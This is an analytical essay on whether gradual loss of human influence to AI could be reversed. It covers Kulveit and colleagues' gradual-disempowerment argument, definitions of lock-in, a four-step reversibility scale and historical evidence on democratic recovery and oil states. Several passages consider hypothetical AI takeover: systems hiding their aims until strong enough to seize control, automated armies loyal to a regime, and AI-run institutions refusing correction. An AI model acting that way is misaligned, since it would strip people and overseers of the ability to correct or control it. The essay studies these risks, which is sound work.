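# Whether lost human influence over the future could be regained, and what that means for acting early

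## What gradual loss of human influence means

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in many small steps, without a coordinated seizure of power. Influence here means people's ability, individually or together, to change what the economy, the state and culture do. For example, a firm might let software choose its suppliers, or a ministry might have an AI model draft its regulations because the model is quicker and other ministries already do so. Each step may make sense to whoever takes it, and may even leave people better off. The worry is that together the steps could produce a society in which people still vote, own shares and watch films, but hardly anything still depends on what they want.

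*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) named the idea and set it out at length. The conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as a position paper, a format for defending a view rather than reporting a result. The paper's evidence is mostly already observable incentives and comparisons with history.

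### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that markets, governments and cultures today mostly produce outcomes that people want, but that nothing in their nature makes them do so. They say the match between these outcomes and what people want is only rough, noting that markets also sustain a trafficking industry and that ideologies have driven people to genocide.

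The second claim is that people maintain this fit through explicit and implicit influence. Explicit influence is used on purpose, such as by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Implicit influence comes from institutions' need for people's work, taxes, service or consent.

Workers exert explicit influence on the economy when they strike. People also exert implicit influence, without having to intend it, by earning and spending wages. Firms need workers, so they pay wages, and people spend that money on what they want, which leads firms to produce it. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US gross domestic product, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of it for over a century.

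Citizens influence the state explicitly, for example through elections, and implicitly, for example through taxation. A government that depends on taxing its citizens' earnings has a reason to keep them educated, productive and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources and tend to grow more independent of their citizens. This is the paper's closest real-world evidence of implicit influence weakening, though even a rentier state needs human soldiers and officials.

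A society influences its culture explicitly when it decides what its schools should teach. People also influence culture implicitly, because beliefs and customs need people to hold them and pass them on. An ideology that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear along with that community, which has put a loose limit on how harmful a culture can become.

Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit kind matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it. Their third claim, which follows from this, is that both kinds weaken if AI removes the need for human work and thought. For example, workers can't put pressure on a firm by striking if it no longer needs them, and a government with automated police doesn't have to worry that its officers will refuse an order.

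Earlier machines such as the steam engine and the computer left people with influence because they took over narrow tasks and freed people to move to more complex ones. The calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues follow the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in arguing that AI could do both parts, across nearly all cognitive work. The strong form of the argument therefore depends on something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work people do. If AI stalled well short of that, people would presumably still be needed for the remaining work and would keep some leverage through it.

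The fourth claim is that societies already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may be better at collecting those rewards. For example, companies have used automated testing and recommendation algorithms to make online content more addictive, and a more capable system could search for human weaknesses much more thoroughly. The fifth claim is that trouble in one societal system spreads to the others, as when a company uses the profits of automation to lobby for lighter rules. The sixth claim is that if all of these societal systems drift away from what people want together, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

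Competition gives companies and states a reason to reduce human involvement. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower and more expensive than a rival that does not, and a state that keeps people in its defence planning may fear falling behind one that has removed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect those that resist this pressure to be replaced by those that give in.

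A version of this may be visible inside the AI industry. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how leading developers are passing research and development work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. At first the agents assist the staff. As they become more numerous and capable, the tasks people still do become bottlenecks, and pressure grows to hand those over too. Pistillo and colleagues include safety assessments and decisions about releasing a model among the functions changing hands. Their endpoint, with no human left in the process, is a forecast, but the sequence is the same one Kulveit and colleagues expect outside the industry.

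### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The severity of the outcome would depend on how far the process goes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but have less and less influence. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, yet investments, state redistribution or a universal basic income keep households comfortable. The state might look efficient and even benevolent, with less crime and better services. Elections still take place, but the politicians who win them ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

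Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture with the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America. Many Indigenous artists there now have better tools and wider audiences than earlier generations had, but their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. Human culture as a whole could similarly flourish while becoming marginal.

In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even while measured economic output is high. Supply chains that people depend on could decline because too few people have the money to buy what they provide.

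The distinction matters for timing because relative disempowerment may not hurt. In a simplified model in the paper, inspired by simulations by Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh, wages grow early in automation and then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks. The model is an illustration, not a forecast. But if events went roughly that way, people would feel richest at about the time they still had the leverage to object, and would have little reason to use it.

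Losing influence would matter even if people remained comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss if people can no longer direct resources towards ends they choose, even where living standards hold up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats even a large, prosperous population as permanently disempowered if it has lost its influence and has no realistic way to regain it.

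### How this differs from an AI takeover

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. As the commentary *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out, the systems need not misunderstand their instructions, turn on their users or collude with one another. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues argue that making individual AI systems obey their designers, the main aim of technical safety research, would not be enough. Gradual disempowerment also requires no seizure of control, unlike the more familiar account of AI catastrophe, in which an AI system hides its own aims until it is strong enough to seize control, or a human group uses AI to do something similar.

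An obvious objection is that human owners would still control every AI. According to the commentary, the economist Tyler Cowen seems to assume this in his response to the paper. The commentary argues that owners who insist on control will lose out to owners who let their systems act alone, and suggests adding this claim to the argument as a seventh premise. That seems logically right, because without it the six claims could describe a world in which a few people hold a great deal of power and the rest hold none, which would be bad in a different way.

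"Gradual" here means that the process has many steps, not that it is necessarily slow. According to the commentary, the whole process might take only a few years.

Gradual loss of human influence differs from one person relying too heavily on a chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, calls the individual problem "situational disempowerment" and treats the societal kind as more permanent and more pervasive. It also suggests a link between the two. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams outcompete people because they are more efficient, but their output departs from what people working alone would have valued, important work could drift from human values even while humans nominally still do it.

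### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea predates its name. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) described "whimpers", in which a civilisation more advanced than ours gradually but irrevocably loses what people value. He thought that near-term choices might determine whether this happened, however long it took, and that preventing it from starting might be the only feasible way to avoid it. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) connected the idea more closely to present technology. He described machine learning that optimises for what people can measure, such as profit or reported crime, while human control over the levers of power slowly stops working, perhaps with no moment at which people agree that things have gone wrong. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) imagined a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another until they need nothing from people.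 In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguished "accumulative" catastrophes, in which smaller harms build up past a threshold, from the "decisive" kind that most earlier writers had in mind.

### The claim of permanence

Kulveit and colleagues say that the loss could be "effectively irreversible", and in their summary they call it "global and permanent". The *Position* version repeats both phrases. The six claims cover how people might lose influence and how far the loss might go, but not whether it would be permanent. The closest they come to this is the statement that the result would be an existential catastrophe, which is usually defined as permanent.

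The paper gives reasons to expect that recovery would be hard. The process would weaken the means by which societies usually correct themselves, such as elections, protest and strikes. In past cases of tyranny or collapse, rulers still needed people, and regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually fell; automation might remove that limit. These are good reasons for concern but not proof, since the paper doesn't explain how people would attempt a recovery and why each attempt would fail. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds beyond which human influence becomes "critically compromised" among the open research questions, and they conclude that it is currently possible to intervene.

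Earlier work does not show that the loss would be irreversible. Critch and Russell stipulate in their story that the change becomes irreversible, without arguing for it. Even in that story, the best ending is a successful shutdown, through which people could regain influence, though decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine would follow.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, develops this point from sociology, objecting that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that makes the danger worse. The societies they describe move towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas people in real societies argue, organise and fight over new technology, so the path could branch or reverse. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the loss of influence would be permanent, which remains unproven, but it does not show that the opposition would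 win. Jedlička offers his historical parallels mainly as illustrations, and the opponents in them could still withhold their labour.

### Why permanence decides when to act

Bostrom separates "endurable" risks, from which humanity can recover, from "terminal" ones, which destroy it or cripple it for good. An endurable disaster can still be dreadful, and his example is a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade. People can handle endurable risks by trial and error, seeing what goes wrong, limiting the damage and doing better next time. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, which Critch and Russell recount, interacting trading algorithms cut the value of the US stock market by more than a trillion dollars within minutes, and people then stepped in and reversed the damage. A terminal risk allows no second attempt, so people have to act before the evidence is complete if they want to avoid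 it.

The same choice arises with human influence. If people could win it back within a few years of noticing the loss, waiting looks attractive. Kulveit and colleagues concede that many safeguards would mean giving up some of the value that AI could bring, and rules written early rest on guesses about harms that may never appear. If people could not win influence back, acting early would have the same drawbacks, but they would have to be weighed against a permanent loss.

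The permanence of a loss is not enough on its own to justify acting early. Early action can also be hard to undo. Bostrom's existential risks include a misguided world government that permanently stops technological progress. And if the permanent loss is far off, there may be time to wait. How much time depends on the point of no return, the moment after which available actions can no longer prevent the loss, even if it is not yet visible. If that moment is forty years away and the remedy takes five years to work, nobody has to begin this year.

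Anyone deciding whether to act early first needs a definition of "irreversible" that distinguishes a very difficult recovery from an impossible one. They can then check whether people would keep the means to regain influence, and look for processes by which losing some influence would lead to losing more. This helps them estimate how long the loss would last and how much time remains before it becomes permanent. Those estimates let them weigh acting now against waiting to learn more, considering whether later action would be better informed or merely weaker. They can choose which measures to take first only after these steps, because a measure that suits a slow, recoverable loss could be far too little for a fast, permanent one.

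## Deciding what would count as irreversible

The simplest definition of an irreversible loss is one that nobody can undo. Writers on the long-term future usually call this "lock-in", and several define it in roughly that way. *Value lock-in*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, describes a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), wrote of key aspects of civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". Outside that debate, *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats lock-in as a stricter form of path dependency, in which a past choice puts the alternatives out of reach.

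Defining an irreversible loss as one that nobody can undo leaves out losses that somebody could undo but never does. Suppose the rulers of a country could restore free elections with a single order, but they and their successors choose not to for a thousand years. The loss would not count as irreversible, because the rulers could give the order any day. The philosopher William MacAskill raises this objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how long the effects of present events could last. He thinks cases like this, in which powerful agents keep shaping society in one way, are among the central ones a definition of lock-in should cover.

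The word "can" is even harder to apply to AI systems. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) rejects Ord's wording because it requires specifying which entities have which options, which is difficult for entities built to dislike certain changes. For example, an AI system designed never to want to hand power back might have every physical means of doing so, and whether it "can" would then depend mostly on how we define the word.

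### Defining lock-in by what is likely to happen

Finnveden and colleagues instead define lock-in by a fall in uncertainty. A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Today, people might keep a great deal of influence over the coming centuries, keep a little, lose it and win it back, or lose it for good. If some event left permanent loss as the only outcome with a non-trivial probability, that loss would be locked in from then on, even if people went on voting and earning wages for another decade. The definition also covers the unwilling rulers, because it depends on what they are likely to do, even if they could act differently.

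Finnveden and colleagues use "probability" here to mean the forecast of an extremely well-informed observer who had watched millions of civilisations like ours, rather than anyone's personal guess. Even this observer would treat things like the weather as random. They can therefore say that an institution has a 50% chance of being very stable, meaning that they don't know whether such an observer would expect it to last. The definition clarifies what permanence would be, but it doesn't make permanence easier to detect, because nobody deciding on AI policy can consult that observer.

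Lock-in in this sense does not require a ruler or a plan. Human extinction counts, and so would groups of settlers leaving through space in different directions, if this made global coordination permanently impossible. The definition therefore fits gradual disempowerment better than the one used two years earlier in Riedel's *Value lock-in notes* (2021), which considered whether an AGI with stable goals could fix those goals permanently. Riedel defines values as locked in when an AGI "singleton" has values that do not change over time. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) uses the term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain.

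Riedel's test is clear because it only requires identifying the top agency and finding out whether its values could change. But it leaves out a world of competing companies and governments where nobody is in charge and people still cannot regain their influence, which is much closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Finnveden and colleagues also define a narrower event, "global value lock-in". In this event, powerful actors who might have ended up adopting many different values all come to hold values from a much smaller set, and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The effects need not be permanent, but they must last for at least millions of years and substantially affect how good the long-run future is.

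This is also an imperfect match for human influence. AI-run firms and ministries could pursue hundreds of different aims, and take up new ones every year, without any of them depending on what people wanted. Every powerful actor could also settle permanently on respecting elections, in which case value lock-in would preserve people's influence. Anyone assessing gradual disempowerment should therefore track human influence itself as well as the range of values among the powerful.

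*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief and proposes loss of diversity within a group as an observable sign. In its simulations, people and AI systems update their beliefs partly by trusting one another, and once that trust passed a threshold, the group settled on a false answer in all 15 runs. The diversity measure could be useful for monitoring. Calling lock-in irreversible is a weaker claim about a model than about a society, though, because people in a society can sometimes change the rules.

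MacAskill gives up on a sharp line because no exact amount of uncertainty is "notable" and no exact fall in it is "significant". He prefers to speak of persistent path-dependence, where an effect could easily not have occurred if history had gone differently, lasts in expectation for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole future, and changes how valuable we should expect that future to be, even in the very distant future. Society can keep changing while such an effect persists. For example, if either the US or China came to dominate the world after the creation of superintelligence, the system of government might change dramatically over time, but which country had won could still affect how well things went.

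These conditions are demanding. If AI-run institutions held power for three hundred years and people then won it back, the loss would probably not meet the persistence condition, because three centuries is a tiny part of a future that could last millions of years. But a government has good reason to care about the roughly ten generations who would live through it, so a loss can be worth preventing even if it falls well short of persistent path-dependence.

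### Showing that a loss is permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses two quantities to distinguish having little influence now from having lost it for good. H stands for people's present agency and runs from 0 (none that matters) to 1 (strong influence). Q is the probability that people keep or regain their agency, given some hazardous process such as the steady delegation of decisions to AI. The probability of permanent loss is 1 − Q. Agency here means the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates, and it doesn't require people to supervise every action.

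The paper gives no measured values for either quantity, but invented ones show why the distinction matters. An elected government at war might suspend elections and hand much of its planning to AI systems. H might fall to 0.2, but Q could be 0.95 if officers, judges and voters all expect the old rules to return. In a peaceful country where people still vote, strike and go to court, H might be 0.8, but Q might be only 0.5 because the government is buying an army that will not need soldiers. The peaceful country is in more danger of permanent loss, and a survey of its people's current influence would not show this.

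A low Q is still an estimate, and neither it nor a long wait shows that people have already lost their influence permanently. If a society has failed to recover after fifty years, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends that an assessment report just that it has not recovered in fifty years. A claim of permanence needs separate evidence of why every realistic route back would stay closed.

This seems like the right standard for claiming that a loss is permanent but a poor one for deciding whether to act, since even a 30% chance of permanent loss might justify a great deal of effort.

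### A scale with four steps

A yes-or-no definition hides differences that matter for policy. It is more useful to sort losses of influence by who could reverse them and at what price:

1. Reversible at ordinary cost: the people affected can undo the loss with the money, staff and legal powers they normally have.
2. Reversible at great cost: people can recover, but only through very large sacrifices or over generations.
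3. Reversible only by the unwilling: someone has the power to undo the loss, but nobody with that power has a motive to use it.
4. Irreversible: nobody could undo the loss, whatever they wanted.

Losses that are much harder to reverse differ from ordinary ones partly in how long they take to reverse, but a long loss is not necessarily permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that after a collapse of civilisation, essential capacities could remain reduced for centuries while recovery was still possible. The category of losses that could be reversed only by those unwilling to do so answers MacAskill's objection. It also matches a distinction drawn by Finnveden and colleagues, who allow for an institution that is stable against everything except certain people's decisions.

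A firm that lets AI choose its new staff can normally go back at ordinary cost by cancelling a contract, hiring some recruiters and accepting a slower process. But this works only while other firms still employ recruiters. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts an economic model of technological lock-in to show how this could change as delegation spreads. The payoff to each user is U = P/C + rn, where P is the quality of the results, C is the cost of the process, n is the level of adoption and r sets how much each user gains from others' adoption. P falls as n rises, because errors go unnoticed and people lose the ability to check the results. But a low C and a growing rn can make delegation attractive anyway, at least at first. If nearly every firm had automated its hiring, one that wanted to go back might find no recruiters to hire, which would make going back more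 expensive.

A tax office that loses its experts starts in a worse position. Suppose AI has examined the accounts of large companies for twenty years, the officials who used to do it have retired, and their successors have only ever approved the results. Parliament can order the office to take the work back, but its staff won't know how to do it. In the model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a society that loses its AI cannot recover a fully delegated skill through policy alone. Retired officials or foreign tax offices might still be able to train new staff. As long as they exist, the loss can be reversed, though with great difficulty.

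If a regime automates its army, the only people able to reverse its rule may be those who don't want to. According to Finnveden and colleagues, past coups and revolutions succeeded either because the regime's essential supporters, such as the military, joined in or stood aside, or because the rebels could win even against them. Automating the army with systems loyal to the regime removes the first possibility, and a large enough gap in power removes the second. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a regime could secure permanent loyalty far more easily from AI supporters than from human ones.

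The rulers could still disband such an army, but they have the least reason to. A foreign power might have both the motive and the means to defeat it, as the Allies did when they ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. The loss would then be reversible, though with great sacrifice. So where this case falls on the scale depends on the state's neighbours as well as its army.

A world in which AI systems run the dominant institutions is the hardest case to classify. If the systems accept correction, people could take back their powers, though perhaps with great sacrifice. If they refuse, there may be no foreign power left to intervene and no human ruler to persuade. Only the unwilling systems could then reverse the loss, and this would remain possible as long as their goals could change. If their goals could never change and nobody could overpower them, the loss would be irreversible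 in practice. Whether AGI would make such stability feasible is a separate question.

The last two steps on the scale might feel the same to people without influence. But unwilling rulers can die, quarrel or change their minds, which leaves some chance of recovery, though one that the people who lost their influence can't control. Someone deciding whether to act early should probably treat a loss that only unwilling rulers could reverse as permanent, unless there is a specific reason to expect them to become willing.

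### When a permanent loss would be a catastrophe

Lock-in is neutral in itself. A well-entrenched constitutional right is locked in too, and Finnveden and colleagues think people might want some basic human rights to last for a very long time. Some stability may be necessary to stop worse values from being locked in later. They find it plausible that a good institution would resist all but a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. That would lock in people's ability to change things, which is close to the opposite of disempowerment. They admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current opinions from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to changing its mind.

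People could be permanently disempowered, in relative terms, and still live comfortably. Whether that would be an existential catastrophe depends on what counts as humanity's potential. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* gives Ord's definition of such a catastrophe, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and treats extinction as only one form of it. Bostrom's older definition also includes outcomes that permanently and drastically reduce the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, so under either definition humanity could survive indefinitely and still suffer an existential catastrophe.

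The loss does not have to be absolutely irreversible to count as an existential catastrophe. In a passage quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Ord allows that a remote chance of recovery may remain, as long as most of humanity's potential is gone. A loss might therefore count even if it could be reversed, if those able to reverse it were unwilling to do so.

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) discusses whether to define a catastrophe by how things actually turn out or by the prospects at the time. Suppose people lost nearly all their influence and, against very long odds, regained it two centuries later. This was an existential catastrophe if judged by the prospects at the time, but might not have been if judged by the outcome. Only a definition based on prospects is of much use to someone who has to decide in advance.

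A permanent loss of influence would be a catastrophe for people who value self-government for its own sake, however pleasant life was. People who care only about welfare would compare the future that AI-run institutions produced with the one people would have built for themselves, and even a comfortable future could fall far short of that.

It also matters whose potential counts. Ord speaks of "humanity" because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes him as saying that the word should include any new kinds of moral agents we create. If AI systems were such agents, a world they ran might fulfil much of this wider potential even if biological humans had no say in it. MacAskill argues that an AI takeover would probably leave behind a growing AI civilisation, so anyone who calls the takeover bad for the long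 term has to judge that this civilisation would be worse than a human-controlled one. He suspects that most readers will agree that it would be worse, but evidence that humans had lost control permanently would not show this.

People are therefore likely to agree less about whether losing influence would be bad than about whether extinction would be. *Existential risk is badly named* argues that extinction and collapse count as bad on many more moral theories than a future in which civilisation merely stops improving. A comfortable but powerless future may divide people similarly, and a government that wanted to prevent one would have to argue that self-government is valuable as well as defend its forecast.

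## Checking whether people would keep the means to win influence back

People who have lost power have mostly regained it by refusing rulers something the rulers needed, such as work, taxes or obedience, or by using an institution that rulers still had to respect, such as an election or a court. Owning capital might offer another way, since shareholders can direct a company without working for it. Whether people could reverse a gradual loss of influence depends on which of these means would still be effective after AI had taken over most of the work.

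### Withholding work, taxes and obedience

A strike works by stopping production until the employer or the government gives way. In August 1980, striking shipyard workers in Gdańsk forced Poland's communist government to accept an independent trade union. Strikers need to be hard to replace and able to go without pay for longer than the other side can go without their work. If AI systems and robots could run a shipyard, a strike would cost its owner almost nothing.

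Some workers could gain leverage for a while, though, even as most lose it. When machines do most of the work at a port, the few technicians who keep them running can close the whole port.

Refusing to pay taxes works because a government without money can't pay its soldiers and officials. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for eleven years but had to recall it in 1640, when he needed money for a war with the Scots. Tax refusal depends on the government raising its money from many people, and Kulveit and colleagues note that states rely on most taxpayers paying voluntarily. If a handful of AI companies produced most of a country's income, the government could tax those companies and ignore a tax strike by households, and the leverage would pass from households to the companies.

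A universal basic income would not give households this leverage back. It could even give the government leverage over households, because the government could threaten to stop the payments. Kulveit and colleagues raise this as a problem with relying on redistribution, which protects people's incomes by making them more dependent on the state at a time when the state needs them less.

Soldiers and officials can refuse to carry out an order even when every other check has failed. In August 1991, a coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Refusal requires people in the chain of command, and they are more likely to refuse when they have friends or relatives in the crowd they are told to attack. A government therefore has to avoid doing too much harm to the groups its forces come from.

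Automation would remove this limit if the machines did whatever the government told them. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI officials, if successfully controlled, would not take bribes, build up independent power or challenge an order out of personal conviction. Having officials who don't take bribes would be an improvement, which is partly why governments might want AI ones. Developers could design an AI system to refuse unlawful orders, but citizens would then be relying on whoever could change the design.

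### Protest, elections and courts

Mass protest shows people how many others share their views and can make a country difficult to govern. It also puts pressure on the regime's supporters, who may change sides if they think the regime will fall. Protesters must be able to organise before the police stop them, and the police must be unable or unwilling to use enough force to clear the streets.

People don't need jobs to protest, so protest might outlast strikes. But Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with sufficiently advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down before it put real pressure on the government. Protesters could use AI too, such as to organise or expose false official claims, but the state would probably have more computing power and data. Protest would also weaken as other means of influence did. A large crowd worries a government partly because it may lead to a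 general strike or a mutiny, and a government with automated factories and police would have less reason to fear either.

Elections let people replace their rulers without overpowering them. They depend on an honest count, a real choice of candidates and an incumbent who leaves office after losing. They also require people as voters rather than as workers, so AI would not directly make elections useless. But winning one might matter less, because a new government might be unable to understand or redirect the AI systems that ran its ministries. And a president who did not need the cooperation of their own supporters would have less reason to accept defeat.

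Courts could stay independent and still lose much of their power. A court can declare a law or an order invalid, but it depends on officials to obey the ruling. Judges also need protection from dismissal, and citizens need to understand the law well enough to bring a case. If AI wrote and interpreted much of the law, citizens might not be able to challenge a decision without an AI system's help. If AI also enforced the law, a ruling would have an effect only if someone changed the system's instructions to match it.

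None of these institutional means depends on human labour as directly as a strike does. This gives some grounds for optimism, but they all rely on somebody to carry out the result. At present, this usually takes many people, and a ruler who wants to ignore a court or an election has to persuade enough of them to go along.

### How often people have reversed a loss of power

The broadest record of political reversals comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that collects ratings of political institutions from thousands of experts. Its researchers study "U-turns", in which a country becomes much less democratic and soon recovers. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) searched for U-turns between 1900 and 2022, using an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. A decline in democracy counted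 if a country's score fell by at least 0.1 in total, and it counted as reversed if a substantial recovery began within five years of the decline's end.

The study found 98 reversals among 204 completed slides away from democracy, or 48%. The share rose from 42% before the mid-1990s to almost 70% afterwards (32 of 46), though another 40 slides were still under way. In 93% of the reversals, the country ended up at least roughly as democratic as it had been at the start.

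These figures include dictatorships that became harsher and then relaxed. V-Dem's *U-turns*, a policy brief from January 2025, gives separate figures for the 99 slides that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. Democracy broke down in roughly 80% of them, but 46% of the 99 ended in a U-turn after a breakdown.

In the successful recoveries, people halted the slide within four years of its start, on average, and reversed it within six. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy made a U-turn back to its previous level after a slide of more than a decade. But the five-year rule excludes many slow recoveries from the count, so this doesn't show that slower recovery is impossible. Argentina's return to democracy in 1983, for example, doesn't count as a U-turn because it came six years after the slide ended. Still, if people took twenty years to notice that they were losing influence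 to AI, the record of quick reversals would be a poor guide to their chances of regaining it.

V-Dem attributes most of the recent U-turns to some combination of courts, elections, opposition parties, civil society and protest. Protecting election integrity played a part in almost half of the U-turns between 2000 and 2023. Independent courts helped by blocking attempts to concentrate power, but legislatures could do little once democracy had begun to decline. Mass protest often helped, though it sometimes led to more repression. Foreign pressure was useful mainly in countries that already had a strong democratic movement.

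Zambia shows how this can work. Its government began restricting free speech and assembly under President Michael Sata, and these freedoms kept declining under his successor, Edgar Lungu. The opposition organised quietly, and its candidate, Hakainde Hichilema, won the 2021 election even though Lungu's rule had looked secure.

According to Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), Hichilema's reforms in Zambia stalled after an initial burst, and his government has since obstructed opposition parties and brought in intrusive cybercrime laws. Their paper, *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, examines whether countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back stayed democratic for at least five years after recovering. Before 1994, 81.8% of recoveries lasted that long. Since then, only two (10.5%) have, in Mali and Malawi, and both countries stopped being democratic in the sixth year.

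Bianchi and colleagues give three main reasons for this. Officials and judges appointed by the old regime can obstruct reform, as Poland's Constitutional Tribunal did after the Law and Justice party lost power in 2023. New leaders often want to keep the extra powers they inherit. Popular attitudes and the international situation have also become less favourable to democracy. The temptation to keep inherited powers could be especially strong with AI. A reforming government that inherited an automated surveillance system might well promise to dismantle it but then keep it because it was useful.

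Chong and Gradstein, in *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery*, are more optimistic that autocracies are weak. Using V-Dem data on 202 countries from 1900 to 2024, they find that autocracies appear to last longer than democracies, but that this advantage largely disappears once they account for the historical composition of the data. They suggest that instability in democracies makes people want a strong central authority, and that the resulting concentration of power later provokes a backlash. That fits with how often reversals happen and how often they fail to last.

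The most recent count is less favourable than the long-run averages. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that 44 countries were becoming less democratic in 2025 and 18 were becoming more democratic, 10 of them through U-turns.

Research on protest movements shows a similar mix of success and decline. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence for a territory. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that nonviolent campaigns did better because more people could join them, and large, varied movements were more likely to win over soldiers, officials and business leaders.

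The success rate has since fallen. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, though violent ones had done even worse. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns had fallen from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3%. Campaigns also relied more on street demonstrations and less on strikes and other forms of non-cooperation, while governments had become better at dividing and discrediting them. AI need not have contributed to this decline, but if campaigns do worse when they rely less on non-cooperation, that is a bad sign for a future in which people have less cooperation to withhold.

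### How far these successes depended on rulers needing people

V-Dem's explanations for U-turns focus on elections, courts and political organisation, which might suggest that people can recover power without much economic leverage. But every government in the data needed human workers, soldiers and officials, so the data can't show what courts and elections would achieve against a government that didn't.

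Chenoweth and Stephan's explanation more clearly suggests that dependence matters. If nonviolent campaigns win largely by persuading a regime's supporters to stop helping it, they need a regime that relies on human supporters. But some reversals happened with little pressure from the country's own people. Many of those in the 1940s took place in European countries that foreign armies had freed from Nazi occupation. The Allies needed their own armies to do this, but they didn't need the German government to depend on the people of the countries it occupied.

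My best guess from this evidence would be worth little without comparing governments that differ in how much they need their people, and the closest comparison available is between governments with more and less oil wealth.

### Using oil states as a test

Rentier states, which Kulveit and colleagues use as an example, allow a rough test of their argument. If implicit influence matters as much as Kulveit and colleagues think, governments that depend on oil income should generally be less democratic than others.

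Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that greater reliance on oil exports was associated with more authoritarian government, including outside the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations: oil income lets governments keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for stronger security forces, and it can make a country richer without moving its people into the kinds of education and work that help them organise. All three have parallels with income from AI.

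Comparing countries can be misleading, though. An oil exporter and its neighbour may also differ in history, borders and earlier institutions, any of which could explain why one is less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by following countries over much longer periods, in some cases back to 1800, and comparing each with its own past. They found no general tendency for countries to become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested the opposite.

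Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the timing matters. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Many governments then nationalised their oil industries and began to collect far more of the money, and Andersen and Ross found that oil hindered democracy in the period that followed. This seems a reasonable explanation for the disagreement, but it suggests a narrower lesson, that oil may be most likely to protect rulers when the income goes straight to them. If so, who receives the income from AI could matter as much as how large it is.

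Norway shows that oil wealth doesn't have to destroy democracy. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) mentions it as an exception among mineral-rich countries because its oil profits go into a state investment fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. V-Dem's scores for 2025 place Norway among the three most democratic countries in the world.

But Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, and its citizens continued to work, pay taxes and staff the government. Norway is therefore good evidence that strong institutions can survive a huge source of independent income, but much weaker evidence that they could survive if the state no longer needed people's labour. Oil-rich autocracies are likewise weak evidence that such income destroys strong democratic institutions, because most of them had none to lose.

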